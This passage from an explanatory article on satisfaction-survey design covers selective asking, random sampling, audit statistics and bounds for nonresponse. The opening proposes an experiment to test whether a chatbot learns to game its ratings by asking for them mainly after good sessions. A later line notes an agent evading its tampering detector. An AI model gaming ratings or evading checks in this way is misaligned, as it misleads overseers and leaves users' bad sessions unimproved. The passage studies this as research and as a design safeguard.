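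No published experiment appears to let a trained language model control when users rate it. *CAFE* (2026) comes close because it trains a search agent to decide when to request feedback, but that feedback is help with the task. The agent's main reward is for a correct answer. Another reward term depends on how attempts with feedback compare with attempts without it, and the agent loses reward for every request after the first. The agent tends to request feedback after something has gone wrong, whereas an agent rewarded for high ratings would have an incentive to ask after things have gone well.

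With a small change, Williams and colleagues' method could test whether a chatbot learns to game its ratings by choosing when to ask for them. The chatbot would do ordinary tasks and could ask for a rating at the end of any conversation. The simulator would record every user's satisfaction, but only the requested ratings would be used for training. The simulated users would judge replies sensibly, so that the chatbot couldn't get good ratings by harmful means.

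The chatbot might learn to ask for ratings selectively without calculating an average. A thumbs-down makes everything the chatbot wrote in that conversation less likely, including the request for a rating. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, 90% of requests after good sessions would get a thumbs-up, compared with 30% after bad ones. Training could therefore encourage requests after good sessions and discourage them after bad ones.

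The experiment would need at least three versions of the chatbot, all limited to requesting ratings in 10% of conversations.

| Who chooses when to ask | What training can change | What the version would show |
|---|---|---|
| A random process | The replies | How much training improves satisfaction when timing is neutral |
| The chatbot | Only the timing of requests | How far timing alone can raise the measured score |
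| The chatbot | The replies and the timing | Whether learning when to ask slows improvement in the replies |

In the second version, the measured score could rise from 66% to 90% while the true score stayed at 66%. The third version matters most for users because, once the chatbot asked only after good sessions, bad sessions would produce no ratings and training would not push the chatbot to improve them. Its true score could then be lower than that of the version with random requests, even if its measured score was higher.

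With 10,000 test conversations and 1,000 ratings, the measured score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a large gap would be easy to see. Scores can vary by more than that between training runs, so the researchers would need to train each version several times. They could also make dissatisfied users less likely to answer, to see whether the chatbot learns to ask people who are both happy and willing to respond.

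In a later version with real people, the researchers could pay a random group to rate every session through a separate service and keep those ratings out of the training data. This would be easier to justify than testing a chatbot that might encourage drug use, because an ill-timed survey does little direct harm.

If the chatbot didn't learn to time its feedback requests, the reason might only be that it rarely tried different times. The starting model should therefore ask for feedback in a random tenth of conversations, so that training includes requests after both successes and failures.

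## Which safeguard prevents which bias

In the proposed chatbot experiment, a random process, not the chatbot, would decide when to ask for ratings. The ratings would still miss unhappy users who don't answer and people who have left, and the chatbot could still flatter users. The safeguards in the earlier cases also address some errors and leave others.

| Case | Who controls the moment | Target | How the score can go wrong | Main safeguard | What it leaves open |
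|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App-store prompts | The developer, within Apple's and Google's limits | Average star rating | Selective asking and answering | Standard prompts and a limit on their number | Prompts timed to follow successes |
| Sales and call-centre staff | Often the employee | Bonus or job security | Selective asking, changed answers | An outside surveyor with a full customer list | Pleas and gifts before the survey arrives |
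| US hospitals | Usually an approved vendor | Public scores and Medicare payments | Selective answering, changed answers | Random sampling, a 42-day window and limits on what staff may say | Patients who don't answer |
| Chat and voice assistants | A fixed chance at Kapa, the course of the conversation at Fin | Satisfaction score | Selective asking, unhappy users leaving | A fixed chance with a cool-off period | People who no longer open the assistant |
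| Google and TikTok recommenders | A random process | Predicted satisfaction | Selective answering | Learned response weights | Differences that recorded traits don't capture |
| LinkedIn's general survey | A random rotation | Net promoter score | Selective answering | The rotation, plus weights | The roughly 99% who don't answer |
| DeepMind's simulated agents | The experimenters | Observed feedback | Changed answers | Decoupled approval | Actions that raise only their own ratings |
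| Agents that control monitoring | The agent | Total reward, seen or unseen | Selective asking | Estimates of unseen rewards | Rewards that the agent can never see |
| Chatbots trained on reactions | The user or the simulator | Thumbs or hearts | Changed answers, selective answering | Filters and separate quality scores | Behaviour that the filters and scores miss |

Selective asking is the easiest of these errors to prevent, because a company can keep whoever benefits from the score from choosing when to ask. The hospital survey comes closest to preventing the other errors too, although most patients don't answer it.

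### A combined design

Suppose a company wants a monthly satisfaction score for an assistant that handles customers' requests. A separate service that the assistant can't read and the product team can't change should decide which users get a survey. It chooses at random at the start of each session, so how the session goes can't affect the choice.

The service must hide the result of the draw from the assistant, which could otherwise take more care in the sessions selected for a survey. If a selected session crashes, the service should email the survey to the user. Otherwise, the worst sessions would drop out of the sample after the draw.

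The service should record the probability of an invitation for every eligible session, including sessions that received no invitation. If the company surveys some kinds of session more often than others, it can then correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, as long as every kind has a probability above zero. The service should also record whether the survey appeared on the screen and whether the user dismissed it, because users who never saw the survey may differ from those who declined it.

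Showing the survey within a fixed window after the session prevents the company from choosing whichever delay gives the best score. The right window depends on when people can judge the result, such as after they have tried to use a booking. Choosing each person's delay at random within the window stops the company from favouring the early or late part, and lets it compare answers after different delays.

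The invitations should go to everyone who used the assistant at the start of the window, including people who have since stopped using it. In the earlier example, 170 dissatisfied users left. Emailing them too would lower the score from 80% to the correct 66% if everyone answered.

If the score describes users, each person should have one chance per month of being surveyed, the first time they qualify, as in LinkedIn's surveys about particular features. If it describes sessions, every session should have the same chance, or the company should weight the answers to correct for unequal chances. In either case, a cool-off period may temporarily exclude someone, but everyone needs a chance of being surveyed within the period the score covers.

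Cool-off periods also create a loophole if any survey can start one. A product team could ask a trivial question about button colours just before an unpopular change and block the random survey stream for a month. The random stream should therefore take priority over the company's other surveys, which shouldn't affect who is eligible for it.

The company should use answers from randomly shown surveys to evaluate the product, and never to adjust the trigger for other surveys. These answers show which kinds of session satisfy people, and a team could use that information to survey mainly the sessions likely to get good ratings. If the assistant also learns from survey answers, it should learn from a separate random sample.

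Choosing the version with the highest score can inflate that score even when the answers come from a random sample. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions, each with a true score of 66%, and collects 1,000 answers for each. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the highest-scoring version will score about 69% on average through luck. Its expected score in a fresh random sample would be 66%.

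Finally, the company should publish the number of eligible sessions, invitations and answers alongside the score, ideally for each kind of session. In the first example of selective asking, readers who see only "84% satisfied, from 100 answers" can't tell that the company surveyed 90 of 600 good sessions and 10 of 400 bad ones.

None of these steps stops the assistant from changing what people feel or report. Decoupled approval helps only if the change affects ratings of every kind of reply equally. The company also needs rules against pleading for high scores or offering rewards for them, and it needs evidence that doesn't depend on ratings, such as a check that the bookings exist.

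### Google's Happiness Tracking Surveys

Google has used parts of this design in its Happiness Tracking Surveys (HaTS). It began developing them in 2006, and by 2014 dozens of its products used them, according to Müller and Sedley. Only users in the random weekly groups described earlier can be invited, so invitations aren't held back until after a success.

The invitation is a link, a banner or a small box that users can see when the page loads. It asks people to help improve the product, wording that Google considers neutral enough to attract more than those who want to praise or complain. Google avoids pop-ups that block the page until the user responds, because they interrupt and often upset people. It also distinguishes HaTS from its "Send feedback" forms, which people tend to use when they have a problem.

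Regular random surveys can show how opinions change after an update. When Google redesigned Drive, its file-storage service, it compared average satisfaction in the weeks before and after the launch. This showed how strongly people disliked the change at first and how long that lasted. A single survey in launch week could have made a temporary reaction look lasting. In another product, users of one language were much less satisfied than others, which led Google to find problems with both the translation and the features.

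HaTS controls who can get an invitation better than it controls who notices or answers it. The invitation link is easy to overlook in some products, and frequent visitors see it more often during their week. *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley* describes how Google later added smiley faces to the answer scale to make the survey more noticeable and raise response rates. Because pictures can affect how people understand a scale, Google also studied how users interpreted the faces. Like other in-product surveys, HaTS misses people who have stopped using the product.

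Müller and Sedley acknowledge that Google hadn't formally tested the questionnaire's validity and reliability. They argue that nonresponse matters less when Google compares scores over time or between versions, because the same bias affects both scores. This argument fails if the change being tested affects who answers, as it does in a simulation in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, also from Google.

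### Audit checks

An auditor can test whether a company is asking selectively by predicting the satisfaction of every session, surveyed or not. The prediction should come from a model trained on the random survey stream, and should use only what the company recorded before the invitation. If Ŝ is the predicted satisfaction and a is 1 for an invited session and 0 for any other, then

selection gap = average Ŝ among invited sessions − average Ŝ among all eligible sessions = Cov(Ŝ, a) / E[a].

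In the example of 1,000 sessions, the gap is 84% − 66% = 18 points, which equals the error in the score. An auditor can find the gap without any answers from the triggered survey.

If the company deliberately surveyed some kinds of session more often, the auditor should weight each invited session by the inverse of its recorded probability of being invited. This should bring the gap close to zero. If it doesn't, the recorded probabilities are probably wrong.

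This check misses selection based on anything the model can't see. For example, a call-centre agent can hear that a caller is angry even if the records contain only the length of the call. Comparing the score from triggered surveys, T, with the score from the random stream, R, can catch this kind of selection. With n_T and n_R answers, the difference T − R has a standard error of

√(T(1 − T)/n_T + R(1 − R)/n_R).

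If T is 84% from 5,000 answers and R is 66% from 1,000, the difference is 18 points with a standard error of 1.6 points, which chance can't plausibly explain. But the difference may be innocent if the two surveys cover different sessions. An auditor checking a survey triggered by purchases should compare it only with random-stream answers from sessions that also ended in a purchase.

The comparison is especially useful after an update, because a real improvement should raise both scores. Of the two projects described earlier, the one that improves bad sessions would raise both scores, but the one that stops showing surveys after them would raise only the triggered score.

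An auditor should also check whether an update changed the number of invitations. If i₁ and i₂ are the invitation rates before and after it, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of eligible sessions, and i the rate for both periods together, then

z = (i₂ − i₁) / √(i(1 − i)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

A z above 3 or below −3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor needs to calculate z separately for each kind of session, because a system can move surveys from bad sessions to good ones without changing the total. In the example of 1,000 sessions, the overall invitation rate stays at 10%, so the overall z is zero. But the rate after bad sessions falls from 10% to 2.5%, which gives a z of about −4.4 with 400 bad sessions in each period.

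The same formula works for response rates. In Google's simulation, about 5,000 people used each version, so the rise from 9% to 15% would give a z of about 9. But equal response rates don't prove that a comparison is fair, because a new version could attract happy respondents and put off the same number of unhappy ones.

The company shouldn't include these checks in a learning system's reward, because the system could learn to evade them, as DeepMind's agent evaded its tampering detector.

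### What a 2% response rate can show

Suppose the company follows the whole design, 2% of people answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. The random invitations have removed selective asking, but the company knows nothing directly about the other 98%. If r is the response rate and m the share of respondents who are satisfied, the true score must lie between

rm and rm + (1 − r).

The lower limit assumes that every nonrespondent is dissatisfied, and the upper limit assumes that every nonrespondent is satisfied. Here the lower limit is 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%, and the upper limit is 1.6% + 98% = 99.6%. Sending more invitations wouldn't narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

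*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a summer 2024 New York Times/Siena College poll. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Dominitz and Manski put his support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. They could calculate this only because the newspaper had published how many people it tried to reach.

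The 50.1% figure is the midpoint of the possible range, which minimises the largest possible error. A midpoint would be useless for tracking a product. In the survey with a 2% response rate, the midpoint would be 50.6%, and raising satisfaction among respondents from 80% to 90% would increase it by only 0.2 points.

A company therefore needs to assume something about nonrespondents, and the answer depends heavily on what it assumes.

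| Assumption | Possible true score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% to 99.6% |
| Between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents are satisfied | 31% to 70% |
| Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied people are more than twice as likely to answer as the other group | 67% to 89% |
| Satisfaction among nonrespondents is at most 10 points lower than among respondents, and no higher | 70% to 80% |
| Nonrespondents are as satisfied as respondents | 80% |

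Dominitz and Manski use a range of 30% to 70% for the poll because about two-thirds of voters identify with one of the two parties, in nearly equal numbers, so it is unlikely that nearly all nonrespondents support the same candidate. Even this evidence comes from a survey with a 4% response rate, and companies rarely have comparable evidence about satisfaction.

Weighting by age or activity doesn't narrow the range of possible overall satisfaction unless the company has good reason to assume a narrower range for nonrespondents in some groups. Without such an assumption, nonrespondents' satisfaction could be anywhere from 0% to 100% within every group.

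A company can also calculate how different nonrespondents would have to be from respondents to change its conclusion. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* develops a method of this kind for research surveys. Suppose a company has promised a score of at least 75% and measures 80%. With a 50% response rate, the true score would miss the target if fewer than 70% of nonrespondents were satisfied. With a 2% response rate, it would miss if fewer than about 74.9% were, because the true score then depends almost entirely on people who didn't answer.

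The usual margin of error measures only the luck of the draw. For a margin of d, the required number of answers is

n = p(1 − p)(1.96/d)²,

where p is the share of people who are satisfied. The table uses p = 50%, which requires the most answers.

| Margin of error | Answers needed | Invitations needed at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 384 | about 19,000 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | about 53,000 |
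| 1 point | 9,604 | about 480,000 |

Google often aims for about 400 or 1,000 answers, in line with the first two rows. Comparing two versions with a margin of 3 points on the difference takes more answers, about 2,100 per version, which requires more than 100,000 invitations for each.

### Paying a random sample of nonrespondents

A company can learn more by choosing some nonrespondents at random and making a much greater effort to reach them. This method, called *double sampling*, dates from the 1930s and 1940s. In the version that Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946, researchers mail a questionnaire and then interview a random subsample of the people who didn't return it.

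Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the subsample would answer. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, drop that assumption and use the worst-case range only for people who ignore both attempts. For a satisfaction survey,

true score = r₁m₁ + (1 − r₁)(r₂m₂ + (1 − r₂)u),

where r₁ and m₁ are the response rate and satisfaction in the original survey, r₂ and m₂ are the same for the follow-up, and u is the unknown satisfaction of people who wouldn't answer either.

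Suppose the company invited 50,000 people and 1,000 answered, of whom 80% were satisfied. It then offers $10 each to 500 randomly chosen nonrespondents, and 350 answer, of whom 60% are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is then between 43%, if everyone who would still not answer is dissatisfied, and 72%, if they are all satisfied. This narrows the range from 98 points to 29, at a cost of $3,500. Random error adds about 4 points at each end, but the original 80% is still clearly too high. Sending another 50,000 ordinary invitations would have reduced the margin of error from about 3 points to 2 but left the 98-point range unchanged.

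Coppock and colleagues tried the method in an experiment on how news articles affect people's views of political division. Of 1,980 participants, 536 didn't complete the second survey. The researchers randomly chose 100 of them and offered $4 instead of the original $1 to complete it, and 72 did. This narrowed the range of possible values for the articles' average effect from 3.25 points to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6. The narrower range still included zero, so the follow-up didn't show whether the articles had any effect, but it ruled out large ones.

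The method assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given originally. Payment could lead them to rate more generously, and someone contacted three weeks later may have forgotten what went wrong. An interviewer may get a more polite answer than an online form. The company can reduce these risks by following up quickly, asking the same question in the same format, and making clear that the payment doesn't depend on the rating.

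Some household surveys invite people online and then send interviewers to a random subsample of those who haven't answered. *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys with Face-to-Face Data Collection* (2023) also describes following up every nonrespondent in randomly chosen areas only. A company could choose a few days at random and follow up everyone who ignored an invitation on those days. This may be easier to organise, but the score would depend more on what happened on the chosen days.

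Offering everyone a payment from the start isn't equivalent. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown that randomly varied the payment people could receive for taking part. Government records showed the employment outcomes of everyone invited, so participants could be compared with nonparticipants. Higher payments increased participation, but they also increased nonresponse bias. Correcting for many recorded traits did little to reduce that bias.

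Raising a survey's response rate can make its result less accurate, because people who decline the survey may differ from people who never see the invitation. Dutz and colleagues found evidence that these two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. Suppose 20 of 100 people answer a satisfaction survey, and 70% of them are satisfied. Another 40 decline, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 40 never see it, of whom 60% are satisfied. The survey's score matches the true score of 70%. If half of those who declined are then paid to answer, the response rate doubles to 40%, but the score rises to 75%.

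A follow-up sent by the same easily missed email could have the same bias. The company should also try text messages, phone calls or letters, and keep the worst-case range for people it still can't reach. Dutz and colleagues tested several ways of using assumptions to narrow that range, and some gave precise answers that were far from the truth.

### The cost of random surveys, and when to use a trigger

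Random surveys interrupt people who are busy or annoyed, while surveys after a success usually come at a more pleasant moment. Asking for a rating right after a failed payment could make an angry customer angrier and lower the rating further. Waiting until the session ends reduces this problem, as long as the company also waits after good sessions. A long enough cool-off period can also prevent lasting harm, as LinkedIn found.

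Cool-off periods slow feedback, especially for small products. With a 12-week cool-off like Google's, a product with 100,000 regular users can invite about 8,300 of them a week. At a 2% response rate, that yields 167 answers and a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Reaching a margin of 3 points would take more than six weeks. A team that needs to know within a day whether an update has broken something should watch error rates and complaints instead.

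Random timing also misses rare problems. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 of a million sessions. If the company surveys 5% of all sessions at random, it sends 50,000 invitations, but only about 50 go to people who encountered the fault. At a 2% response rate, about one of them answers.

A company can legitimately use a survey triggered by an error message to investigate the error. A detailed complaint can help show what went wrong even if the person who wrote it isn't a typical user. The answers become misleading only if the company reports them as the satisfaction of all its users.

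A triggered score can also be legitimate if it describes only the people who meet the trigger. LinkedIn's survey about searching, for example, describes members who have searched. But the trigger shouldn't depend on the outcome. Showing the survey after any search gives a fair sample of searches, while showing it only after searches that led to a click leaves out many of the failures.

The company can include the fault in its overall score by surveying every affected session and 5% of the rest. This adds about 950 invitations to the original 50,000 and raises the expected number of answers about the fault from 1 to 20. With inverse propensity weighting, each answer from an unaffected session counts 20 times as much as an answer about the fault.
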